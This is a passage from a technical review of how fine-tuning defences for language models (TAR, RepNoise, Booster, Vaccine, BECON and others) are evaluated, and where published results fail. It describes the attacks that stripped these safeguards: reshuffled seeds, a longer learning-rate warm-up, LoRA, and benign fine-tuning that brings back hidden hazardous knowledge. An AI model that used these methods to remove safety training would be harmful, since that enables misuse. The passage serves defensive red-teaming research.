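A team that proposes a defence usually chooses the model, attacks and measures used to test it. Hossain and colleagues recorded which of six common measures four such papers had used. No safety measure appeared in more than one paper, and MMLU was the only capability measure that appeared in two. Papers also differ in what they allow the attacker and the defender to do, and Li and colleagues argue that these assumptions determine whether two methods can be compared.

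The table below shows the original tests of six defences. TAR has two rows because Tamirisa and colleagues tested its two versions differently. WMDP is their set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, MT-Bench rates conversation, and SST2 is a sentiment-classification task. The entries for Vaccine, Booster, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) come from Hossain and colleagues' chart and list of released models, and from Nguyen and colleagues' description of earlier work. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

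| Defence | Base model | Attack data and harmful share | Attack steps | Safety measure | Capability measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (knowledge) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Text on a hazardous subject, 100% in most attacks | 500 | WMDP | MMLU, before the attack |
| TAR (refusal) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 541 chats that comply with harmful requests, 100% | About 170 or 340 | Success of HarmBench jailbreaks | MT-Bench, before the attack |
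| Vaccine | — | — | — | BeaverTails | MMLU and SST2 |
| Booster | — | BeaverTails mixed with harmless examples | — | BeaverTails test questions | — |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | — | — | — | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| LAT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | — | — | StrongREJECT and a GPT-4 judge | — |
| Triplet | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B | HarmBench requests, no fine-tuning | 0 | HarmBench judge and StrongREJECT | MMLU and GSM8K, before the attack |

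The zero in the last row matters because fine-tuning can reverse a ranking. Of the five models that Tamirisa and colleagues subjected to fine-tuning attacks on refusals, circuit breakers had the lowest jailbreak success rate before the attacks (1.4%) and TAR the highest (31.4%). After the attacks, TAR had the best result and circuit breakers the worst. The triplet defence's good results against prompts and embedding attacks therefore don't show where it would rank after fine-tuning.

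### The share of harmful data

Even among tests that involve fine-tuning, the share of harmful data can determine whether a defence appears to work. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, most of them mathematics problems from GSM8K, and varied how many were harmful. They then asked each model 699 malicious questions and calculated its harmful score, the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged. Lisa is a defence applied during fine-tuning that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples.

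| Harmful share | No defence | Vaccine | Booster | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 10.68 | 7.15 | 1.76 | 3.05 |
| 10% | 15.59 | 13.07 | 2.91 | 3.82 |
| 15% | 19.06 | 19.55 | 5.10 | 4.62 |
| 20% | 23.94 | 23.60 | 9.06 | 5.86 |
| 25% | 27.85 | 29.33 | 13.49 | 8.16 |

Vaccine cuts the harmful score by a third when 5% of the data is harmful, but at 25% it does slightly worse than no defence. Booster has a lower harmful score than Lisa at 5% and 10%, but a higher one from 15% upwards. Each number is an average of three runs, and some of the gaps are smaller than one percentage point, so the exact crossing points are uncertain. The trend is clearer, with Booster's score rising almost eightfold between 5% and 25% while Lisa's less than triples.

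All of these shares are far below the 100% that someone who holds the weights can use. The table has no results at 100%, although the trend is not encouraging for Vaccine or Booster.

The harmless part of the data also affects the results. With 20% harmful data, Vaccine made almost no difference when the other examples were mathematics problems, but it raised the harmful score from 36.29 to 44.16 when they came from SST2. The base model matters too. On the same SST2 mixture, Vaccine lowered the score of Qwen-2-7B from 33.86 to 29.80 but raised that of Gemma-2-9B from 40.77 to 51.65. The ranking of Booster and Lisa also depends on the model. On the mathematics mixture, Lisa did better on Llama-2-7B (5.86 against 9.06), and Booster did better on Qwen-2-7B (2.19 against 3.91).

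Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier papers, including Booster's, drew the harmful examples for safety training, attack and evaluation from overlapping subsets of BeaverTails. This overlap probably favours defences such as Booster that train on harmful answers, because their training data already includes part of the attack data. Vaccine would gain less because it trains only on safe answers.

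### What a number of steps means

Casper and colleagues reported that authors claim their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that they withstand only several hundred. Much of this gap probably arises because authors attack their own defences too gently, but a step is also a poor unit for comparing attacks. In one step a model may process 16 examples or 64, all of them harmful or only a few, and the learning rate determines how far the weights then move.

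Two of the attacks described above show how misleading the number of steps can be. Nguyen and colleagues' standard attack goes through 1,000 examples 20 times in batches of 16, which takes about 1,260 steps. Since 20% of the examples are harmful, the model processes a harmful example 4,000 times. Most of Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks on refusals go through 541 harmful examples 10 times in batches of 32. This takes only about 170 steps, but the model processes a harmful example 5,410 times. A defence that survived the longer attack could easily fail the shorter one. Nguyen and colleagues also train LoRA matrices, while Tamirisa and colleagues train all the weights.

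Results for a single defence also depend on when the attack stops. Nguyen and colleagues kept the harmful share at 20% and increased the size of the customer's data set. Booster's harmful score was 1.62 with 500 examples, 9.06 with 1,000, 31.76 with 1,500 and 44.49 with 2,500. Larger data sets contain more harmful examples and also take more steps, so this experiment can't separate the two causes. Still, a result at 500 examples is a poor guide to one at 1,500. Booster's score also rose sharply with a higher learning rate or more passes through the data.

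A paper that claims resistance to 1,000 steps therefore needs to report at least the batch size, the learning rate, the share of harmful training examples and which weights the attacker trained. Without these details, nobody can tell how much of the gap that Casper and colleagues describe comes from weak attacks and how much comes from measuring attacks in different units.

### Capability before fine-tuning or accuracy after it

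Authors measure whether a defended model is still useful in two different ways. Tamirisa and colleagues give the model a general test before anyone attacks it, which measures how much worse the defence makes the model for every user. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tune the model on a customer's data and measure its accuracy on the customer's task, which shows whether a fine-tuning service could still sell its product.

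A defended model can lose general knowledge and still learn well from harmless fine-tuning data. TAR's knowledge version lost more than 12 points on MMLU before any attack, yet it learned economics normally from clean text. A paper that reported only the economics result would have missed the defence's main drawback. After fine-tuning on the mathematics mixture, Llama-2-7B solved 16.27% of test problems with Booster and 10.90% without it, so Booster seems to improve the model. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test general knowledge before fine-tuning, and the gain in mathematics doesn't rule out a loss of general knowledge.

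The same damage can even count against a defence under one measurement and not under the other. If harmful fine-tuning ruins a defended model's general abilities, as it did with TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues do not count this against the defence. Under Nguyen and colleagues' test, the same damage would probably lower accuracy on the customer's task, because the customer's data contain the harmful examples, and the defence would score worse. Each judgement makes sense for the adversary that the team has in mind, but it does not make sense to put the resulting scores in one ranking.

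A defence's measured effect on accuracy also depends partly on the task chosen for the test, and that choice can hide a loss. On Llama-2-7B, Lisa reduced accuracy on SST2 only slightly, from 92.70% to 92.51%, but on GSM8K accuracy fell from 10.90% to 9.23%, so the model solved about 15% fewer problems. With Vaccine, accuracy fell by three points on news classification and rose by almost one point on mathematics.

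### Two defence papers from 2026

Practice has changed, and two recent papers each combine two techniques in one defence. Antibody, from Nguyen and colleagues, flattens the loss on harmful examples during safety training, then gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine's embedding perturbation with Booster's penalty.

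| | Antibody | Hybrid defence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Llama-2-7B |
| Attack data | BeaverTails mixed with one of four ordinary tasks | BeaverTails |
| Harmful share | 0% to 25%, usually 20% | 100% |
| Attack length | Usually 20 passes through 1,000 examples | One pass through 500 examples |
| Safety measure | Flagged answers to 699 questions | Moderation score, refusal rate and keyword score on 10 questions |
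| Capability measure | Accuracy on the fine-tuned task | None |
| Undefended control | Yes | No |
| Runs per result | Three, except on one task | One |

Nguyen and colleagues used better methods than the papers whose data overlapped. They built separate data sets for safety training, attack and evaluation, tested several proportions of harmful data, and included an undefended model. But Antibody's best results assume that the provider controls the fine-tuning. In that setting, it reduced the harmful score on the mathematics mixture to 1.24. With ordinary fine-tuning and only the part of safety training that flattens the harmful loss, the score was 13.02, which is worse than Booster's 9.06. That test left out the refusal term in Antibody's safety training, so 13.02 may understate the protection in the weights. It is still a better estimate than 1.24 of the harmful score when someone downloads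 the model and fine-tunes it themselves.

In Akram and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of the defences depends on the measure. After the attack, the hybrid had the best moderation score, at 0.315 against 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone (lower is safer). But it refused only 20% of the harmful requests, compared with 50% for Booster and 30% for Vaccine. In a second run with the same configuration, the hybrid refused 40%, which is four of the ten questions instead of two. Akram and colleagues calculate that even the gap between 50% and 20% is not statistically significant. They also acknowledge the missing control, without which the experiment can't show that any of the three defences helped.

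Both papers test Vaccine and Booster on Llama-2-7B with harmful data from BeaverTails, and both use LoRA matrices of the same rank. Their Booster results are still hard to compare because they trained the model differently. Nguyen and colleagues ran safety training for 20 passes at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, and Akram and colleagues for 3 passes at $1\times10^{-5}$. Such choices can change the results a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues cut Booster's safety data from 4,972 examples to 1,000, its harmful score on the mathematics mixture rose from 9.06 to 43.49.

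Testing practice has therefore improved in places but is still not standardised. Neither paper measures general capability before fine-tuning or searches for the strongest attack on each defence. TamperBench, like its forerunner SafeTuneBed, offers a common procedure, but it can only help if researchers who develop new defences use it, or if somebody else runs it on their models.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

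Let $\theta_0$ be an undefended model and $\theta_D$ the same model with defence $D$. Let $H_B$ be the harmfulness of a model after a fixed set of attacks with budget $B$, and $U$ its capability before any attack. A comparison needs two differences for each defence:

$$\text{benefit} = H_B(\theta_0) - H_B(\theta_D), \qquad \text{cost} = U(\theta_0) - U(\theta_D).$$

In Tamirisa and colleagues' results, the refusal version of TAR reduced jailbreak success by 8.6 percentage points compared with the undefended model (from 72.5% to 63.9%), but it also lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.8 points out of 10 (from 8.1 to 6.3). They also tested RepNoise, which scored 74.5% and 6.2, but they applied it to a different base model, Llama-2-7B, and gave no scores for that model without a defence. The same differences therefore can't be calculated for RepNoise, and its worse scores may reflect the base model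 as much as the defence.

Every defence in a comparison should start from the same base model. If a defence adds safety data, the undefended control should receive ordinary training on the same data, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise the effect of the extra examples is counted as an effect of the defence.

The attacks should also be the same for every model, and none of their data should appear in the defences' training. The attacker should have the same budget of data, computation and trial runs against each model, but the learning rate can vary, since the most damaging rate may differ between models. The questions, the judge and the method of sampling answers should stay the same.

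Testers should run the same capability test on the original model and the defended one. They should also test the attacked model's capability. Accuracy on a customer's task is worth reporting too, but separately.

Whether to test a defence's released checkpoint or retrain the defence depends on the claim being tested. The checkpoint is better for checking whether a published model is as durable as claimed, because a failure can't then be due to a mistake in retraining. Hossain and colleagues tested the released checkpoints of five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, including those trained with the triplet defence and TAR.

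Testers need to retrain a defence when its weights were not released, when the available checkpoints have different base models, or when they want to know whether the method works on a newer model. Retraining also lets them repeat the defence's training with several seeds, which they can't do with a single checkpoint. However, a poor result may come from faulty retraining rather than from the defence itself. If a checkpoint exists, testers can first retrain the defence on the original base model and check that it behaves like the checkpoint before applying the defence to other models.

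## Do published results hold when the same model is attacked again?

The most direct check on a published result is to download the released model and attack it again. Qi and colleagues did this with RepNoise and TAR in their work on durable safeguards. They chose these defences because both papers clearly defined the assumed attacker and what would count as a failure. They also contacted both teams to confirm that they were testing the methods correctly.

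Qi and colleagues kept their attacks mostly within what the original papers claimed the defences could withstand. Their harmful fine-tuning runs on RepNoise used the original paper's three learning rates and at most 10,000 examples. For TAR, they tested the version that restricts biosecurity knowledge, using attacks of 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed at the time that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues found that the original attacks could plausibly produce the published scores, but small changes to the tests gave much worse results for both defences.

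### The same attack with the data reshuffled

Fine-tuning normally presents the training examples in a random order, which is set by a number called the seed and affects the final weights. The RepNoise code did not shuffle the examples, and it always chose the model's most probable next token when generating answers, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else in the test, and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

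The original code without shuffling reproduced the published scores, which fell within the range of the new ones. But at learning rates of $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, the most harmful model from the five runs was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7b-Chat after the same attack.

TAR's published results did not hold up either. On the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, Llama 3 8B Instruct scores about 71% without a defence. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks in this test failed completely against TAR, and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three brought accuracy above 60% at least once.

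Qi and colleagues found that a software library the TAR code used to prepare the data could replace the intended random order with a fixed one, or override the user's chosen seed. Someone could therefore run the attack with several seeds and get the same order each time without noticing. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the data before passing it to the library.

Fixing the order makes an experiment easy to repeat, which is useful when looking for mistakes. It is a poor way to test security because the attacker can choose the seed. If an attack succeeds in a single run with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is

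$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance ($1 - 0.8^5$) of succeeding at least once in five runs. Repeating the attack also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning RepNoise on 10,000 examples takes about $9\times10^{16}$ operations, so five runs use about as much compute as one of the smaller attacks on TAR.

### The code that runs the attack

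Two programs meant to run the same attack can get different results. Rosati and colleagues wrote their own training code to attack RepNoise, and Qi and colleagues found a mistake in it. The code measured prediction error on every token, including the user's question and the padding, which is filler that makes all the examples in a batch the same length. Part of each update therefore taught the model to predict filler instead of harmful answers.

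Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used Hugging Face trainer and measured the error only on the answers. The attacks became more consistent, and the RepNoise model became about as harmful as the undefended one. The same trainer also made attacks on TAR more reliable, although for those they still trained on the whole text, as in the original evaluation.

The RepNoise comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the trainer, because the researchers also generated the new version's answers with some randomness. This can change a harmfulness score even if the weights stay the same. But the undefended model went through the same procedure, so the randomness is unlikely to explain why the difference between the two models disappeared.

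RepNoise's data overlapped, as Booster's did. About 75% of the test examples appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack the model, which could have biased the published scores in either direction. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions that did not overlap, and RepNoise still did no better than the undefended model.

A bug in an attack is easy to miss because it tends to produce the result that a defence's developers hope for. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend attack code that many people have already used and checked. Using such code wouldn't have revealed the overlap in the data, which has to be checked separately.

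### A gentler start

One of the original attacks on TAR increased the learning rate gradually at the start (warm-up) and then held it constant. Its results varied widely between random seeds, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and let the learning rate decline afterwards. Their attack used the same data, number of steps and amount of computation, but it succeeded consistently.

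Qi and colleagues arrived at this change by examining the failed attacks. During the first few steps, the gradients (which determine the direction and size of each update) were extremely large, and the model's prediction error rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these steps damaged the model by moving its weights too far. Smaller first steps largely avoided the spike in error, which then fell smoothly towards zero.

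Much of TAR's protection may therefore have come from making the start of fine-tuning unstable. This is only a suspicion, but it led the researchers to a successful attack, which is some evidence for it. The attack also shows why the number of attacks in a test can be misleading. Twenty of the original 28 attacks on the biosecurity version used the same data with different training settings, and none of them combined a long warm-up with a declining learning rate.

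Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found TAR weak against LoRA, but only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, so these failures had little effect on the average in their main results. Qi and colleagues confirmed that a LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard.

### The wording around the question

The way a question is presented can change the score even when the weights stay the same. Testers normally present each WMDP question as plain text and check which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. Models such as Llama 3 usually receive text with a special marker at the beginning and in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Qi and colleagues tried the biosecurity questions with and without the marker and with and without the template. TAR v1 and v2 are two versions of the biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues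 released.

| Format of the question | No defence | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The opening marker alone raised the score of TAR v1 by almost 16 percentage points. Adding the template lowered the undefended model's score by 15 to 23 points, although its knowledge of biology hadn't changed. The score probably fell because a model in a chat tends to begin its answer with a sentence, so the probabilities of the four letters as the first token are a poor guide to which answer it would give.

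To get round this, Qi and colleagues let TAR v1 write out its answers in full. GPT-4o and human readers separately identified the option chosen in each answer. TAR v1 scored above 45% by either method, but no better than chance on the standard test. TAR v2 did not show a similar increase.

### A low score is not proof that the knowledge is gone

The result for TAR v1 shows that WMDP accuracy can be at chance while the model still has much of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. A model might fail to name the right letter but give the right answer in a sentence. Qi and colleagues therefore suggest also fine-tuning the model on data unrelated to the removed subject, since such data cannot bring back knowledge that is really gone.

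TAR v2 failed this check. The researchers fine-tuned it on the retain set, a collection of text on which the defence is supposed to preserve performance, and its accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. The conclusion depends on the retain set being free of hazardous biology. That is reasonable to assume but worth checking, because an earlier version of TAR's retain data turned out to contain a lot of biology.

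The evidence on RepNoise does not have this weakness. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the released model on 100 harmless examples, using two sets. One contained ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca that earlier researchers had picked out as likely to weaken safety training. The other contained harmless requests with answers in the voice of an obedient assistant. Fine-tuning on either set restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions and took less than half the computation of the 10,000-example attack. Since the examples contained no harmful information, the model must still have held that information after RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues had described as removing it.

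TAR v2 passed the test with different templates but failed the one with unrelated data, so neither test is enough alone. A model that passes both may still contain information that another prompt or training set would bring out. This is why Qi and colleagues advise caution about any claim that a model has "unlearned" something.

### Damage that the original tests missed

A defence can also harm a model in ways that its authors did not measure. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a loss of general knowledge on MMLU, and Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on the two TAR models. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, HumanEval tests programming, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true and informative. The last two rows show how often the model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better there.

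| Test | No defence | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR lowered MMLU scores by about ten points (first row), but the models could hardly do school mathematics any more, because they often produced strings of unrelated word fragments instead of a solution. MMLU scores don't reflect this failure because each answer is a single letter. Qi and colleagues ran each capability test with and without the opening marker, and the figures here are the better of the two results. With the marker, TAR v2 scored 0.1% on GSM8K and zero on HumanEval.

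The researchers also wrote 100 elementary biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with the help of GPT-4o. TAR v2 often answered these with gibberish too. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is how unpredictable the answers were to GPT-2, an older language model. The perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for TAR v1 and 16.4 for TAR v2. TAR v2 hid its hazardous knowledge better than TAR v1, but it was much worse at answering harmless questions on the same subject.

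The last two rows are perhaps the most surprising because, even before any attack, both versions complied with more harmful requests than the original model. Qi and colleagues think the additional training may have made the model forget some of its refusal training. A developer who used TAR to block access to biosecurity knowledge could therefore have released a model more willing to help with other kinds of harm.

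### How TAR's authors responded

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the retain set for TAR v1 contained many biology texts, so the model had been rewarded for keeping some of the knowledge that another part of the training was meant to remove. They took these texts out, retrained the model and released it as TAR v2. Qi and colleagues had already finished testing v1, but at Tamirisa and colleagues' request they used v2 for most of their published results. The biology texts would explain why v1 did so much better on the biosecurity questions when the format changed.

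The shuffling fault may matter more for TAR than for other defences, because TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. If the same library also fixed the order of the data in those simulations, the original tests used orders that the model had already been trained against. A new seed would then have produced an order that was absent from training, which could explain some of the difference between the published scores and the new ones.

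Tamirisa and colleagues make a much narrower claim in the revised paper. They now write in the abstract that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", whereas the earlier version said thousands. They report 26 test attacks instead of 28, and give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. This limit is a tenth of the 5,000 steps they claimed earlier, and it agrees with what Casper and colleagues say about independent tests of the best defences.

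Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for 1,000 steps. They contradict the original claim but don't directly test the narrower one, that the model resists for 500 steps, because a model might resist for 500 steps and fail before 1,000. The narrower claim is easier to check, although a limit of 500 steps won't discourage an attacker who can run 1,000. A fair check would use several random seeds, a learning-rate warm-up and LoRA, all within the 500 steps.

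### What a result from one seed can support

The more recent *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for how much the seed can matter. It proposes a defence called BECON, which, like Booster, flattens the loss on harmful examples around the released weights. BECON also makes the loss much more sharply curved in some directions than in others, which tends to slow fine-tuning. Several of the researchers had also worked on Antibody.

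Nguyen and colleagues trained BECON, RepNoise and TAR on Llama-2-7B and attacked each model by fine-tuning it on purely harmful data, varying the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). To save computation, they used one seed for each result in the main comparison. BECON had a lower harmful score than RepNoise in most settings, but RepNoise's score was lower at 20 epochs and at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. They therefore ran BECON and RepNoise with three seeds in these two settings. The table gives the harmful scores.

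| Attack and defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

The main comparison uses the first seed, the only one with which RepNoise came out ahead. With either of the other two, BECON would have won in both settings. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own RepNoise model, so some of the variation may come from training the defence and not just from the attack. But the variation is consistent with what Qi and colleagues found when they repeatedly attacked the released RepNoise model.

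These figures give a rough idea of how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it means much. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the difference at 20 epochs is

$$\sqrt{14.84^2 + 1.66^2} \approx 14.9.$$

A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it exceeds about two standard deviations, which here is 30 points. The original difference was under 12 points. At the learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the threshold is about 40 points. The original difference there was 24.7 points, the largest between these two defences in the comparison, but it shrinks to less than one point in the averages.

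Three seeds are still too few to decide which defence is better on average. BECON's mean at 20 epochs is 6.8 points lower, but the standard error of that difference is about 8.6 points. The standard deviations are also uncertain, since each comes from only three runs.

The choice of settings to rerun was also somewhat one-sided. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two they reran as the ones in which RepNoise did better, but their results also show it ahead at 50 epochs (43.35 against 50.21) and at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ (52.36 against 54.79). They did not rerun those, or any of the settings in which BECON had won. RepNoise may have been lucky in the two settings they reran, but it could equally have been unlucky in some of the others.

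A few conclusions are reliable even with one seed. After five epochs, TAR scored 42.63 and BECON 1.00, and only a very unusual seed would reverse that order. After 100 epochs, all five defences in the extended comparison, which adds Vaccine and Booster, scored between 51.9 and 59.4, so none of them was keeping the model safe by then. But the comparison has no undefended model, so it is unclear whether the defences still helped a little.

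The exact ranking of the defences is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues point out that BECON is the only one of the five defences to finish in the top three in every setting. But at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, it beat Booster to third place by 0.86 points, about as much as BECON's results vary between seeds.

Some experiments are less noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into a customer's data, a simplified version of BECON lowered the harmful score of Qwen-2-7B by between 11 and 27 points, depending on the customer's task. The standard deviation over three seeds was at most 1.5 points. One seed would have been enough to show that the defence helped, but the researchers could only know this after running the others.

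A single successful attack proves that a model can be broken, because an attacker could use the same seed, but a single failed attack is little evidence about what the next seed will do. Each score in a single-seed table is therefore a lower bound on the worst case in that setting. RepNoise's score of 15.74 was accurate for that run, but the worst case turned out to be at least 44.35. Judged by the highest of the three scores instead of the average, BECON does better in both settings, by 17 points in one and 12 in the other.

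The formula for repeated attacks also gives the number of runs needed to support a claim of resistance. If all $n$ runs of an attack fail, the true success rate could still be as high as the $q$ that solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$. Any rate up to that $q$ would produce $n$ failures in a row at least 5% of the time.

| Runs, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
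| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

Five runs were enough for Qi and colleagues because they were looking for cases where the defence failed, and they found some. If the attack had failed in all five runs, it could still have been one that works almost half the time.

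## Can a defence be rebuilt from its paper?

A new attack on a released checkpoint tests only one set of weights. A developer who wants to protect a different model has to train new weights, and needs to know whether the method works when someone other than its creators implements it. Hossain and colleagues wanted to compare defences on the same base models, so they built their own versions of seven defences for TamperBench and gave each a small validation test.

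Rerunning a defence means using the authors' checkpoint, or their code and settings, to test the published result. Re-implementing it means writing the method again or porting it to another code base, to test whether other people can get the same effect. Retuning it means keeping the method but searching for new settings, to find out how well it can work on a particular model.

### The seven ports

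| Defence | Setting changed from the paper | Validation test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | — | LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT 0.18 → 0.03 |
| Triplet | — | GCG prompts against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Attack success 15% → 5% |
| CTRL | 5 epochs instead of 50 | LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | StrongREJECT 0.58 → 0.37 |
| RSN-Tune | — | Benign fine-tuning | No improvement found |
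| SDD | Learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ instead of $5\times10^{-7}$ | Fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 examples | Protection at 10, loss of capability at 50 and 100 |
| T-Vaccine | — | Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data | 7% of answers harmful (paper: 14.97%) |
| TAR | — | The five attacks on refusals from the TAR paper | Mean StrongREJECT 0.760 → 0.717 |

The arrows point from the undefended model to the defended one. Hossain and colleagues say they used the default settings from the original papers, but they had to change one for CTRL and SDD, so those two ports involve some retuning by hand.

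Booster passed its test, but the attack was mild. It brought the undefended model to only 0.18. In the main experiments, where Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings of each attack on each model, undefended models of similar size scored above 0.8. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result in *SDD*, where they ran Booster on Llama-2-7B as a rival to their own method. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, 66.7% of the Booster model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 56.7% for the undefended model. Booster's percentages in that comparison are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test questions, so the gap is probably only three answers. That is too few to show that Booster made the model less safe, but there is no sign that it protected the model either.

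The triplet defence also passed, but its test, like those in the original paper, involved no fine-tuning. The reduction from 15% to 5% is similar to the one Simko and colleagues reported for the same type of attack on the slightly older Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the port seems to do what the method was designed to do.

Hossain and colleagues found that SDD had little defensive effect at the paper's learning rate, so they used one 40 times higher. A mismatch in the batch size, the number of epochs or the optimiser could explain the difference. They then used the new rate to try to replicate the paper's main results. In the SDD paper, Chen and colleagues reported that no answers from the defended Llama-2-7b-Chat received the highest harm rating after training on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues' version didn't match these results exactly, but it did protect against the 10-example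 attack, and the two larger attacks reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score.

SDD is supposed to cause that loss of capability, but the original evidence for it lacks a control. Chen and colleagues report that the defended Llama-2-7b-Chat fell from 47.04% to 29.33% on MMLU after harmful fine-tuning, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their table has no score for an undefended model after the same attack, so some of the fall may come from the attack rather than the defence.

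CTRL has a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues cut the training to 5 epochs because 50 made the model forget much of what it knew. Even then, Llama 3 8B models trained with the port scored about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.4 before the defence and about 0.1 for guessing among ten options. The models kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. Without the examples, they often repeated a single word or gave wrong answers. CTRL's own helpfulness rating had shown no such damage.

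Rewriting the training text, the distinctive part of CTRL, doesn't seem to be the cause. Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same mix of data without rewriting it, and that model did just as badly. This control also raises a doubt about the validation result, because a damaged model gives vaguer and less convincing answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score even if it refuses nothing. The drop from 0.58 to 0.37 could therefore come partly from the damage. Attacking the model trained on the unrewritten text would show how much of the drop is due to CTRL.

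The port of T-Vaccine did better on safety than the paper reported. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a defended Llama-2-7B on a customer's data with 10% harmful examples. A moderation model flagged 14.97% of its answers to malicious prompts, and its accuracy on the customer's task was 92.4%. The port, which copies most of the original code, had 7% of its answers flagged and reached 91.2% accuracy. The gap of about 8 points in flagged answers is nearly as large as T-Vaccine's reported lead over Vaccine in the same setting (14.97% against 23.75%). A lead of that size in one table is therefore weak evidence for a ranking, since two teams using much of the same code can get results that differ by almost as much.

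The replicated result also comes from an easy setting. In the original experiments, the share of flagged answers rose to 48.30% when 40% of the data was harmful. When Hossain and colleagues applied the port to Llama 3 8B models, the models' MMLU-Pro scores fell to about 0.08, as they did with CTRL. The models copied worked examples, stopped before answering or refused harmless questions.

Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their port of RSN-Tune protects refusals during benign fine-tuning. The original code also showed no effect when they tested it, so the port is probably not the cause. But they don't report how much benign fine-tuning harmed the undefended model in these tests, and if the harm was small, even a working defence would have shown little effect.

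TAR's small effect is fairly close to the one reported in its own paper. The port copies the original code, and Hossain and colleagues tested it with the five attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had used on the refusal version. TAR lowered the mean StrongREJECT score by 0.043, or about 6%. In the original paper, jailbreak success fell by about 12%, also in relative terms. The measures differ, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable, and some of the 0.043 drop could be noise between runs.

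### Two methods called TAR

The code released with T-Vaccine contains its own version of TAR, which Hossain and colleagues call TAR-V. The two versions simulate different attacks. In the original, the attacker takes 64 steps with AdamW, an optimiser that scales the update for each weight separately and carries momentum from one step to the next. In TAR-V, the attacker takes one step of SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

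Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss at the released weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ the step size. TAR-V then trains the defence on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta - \alpha g),$$

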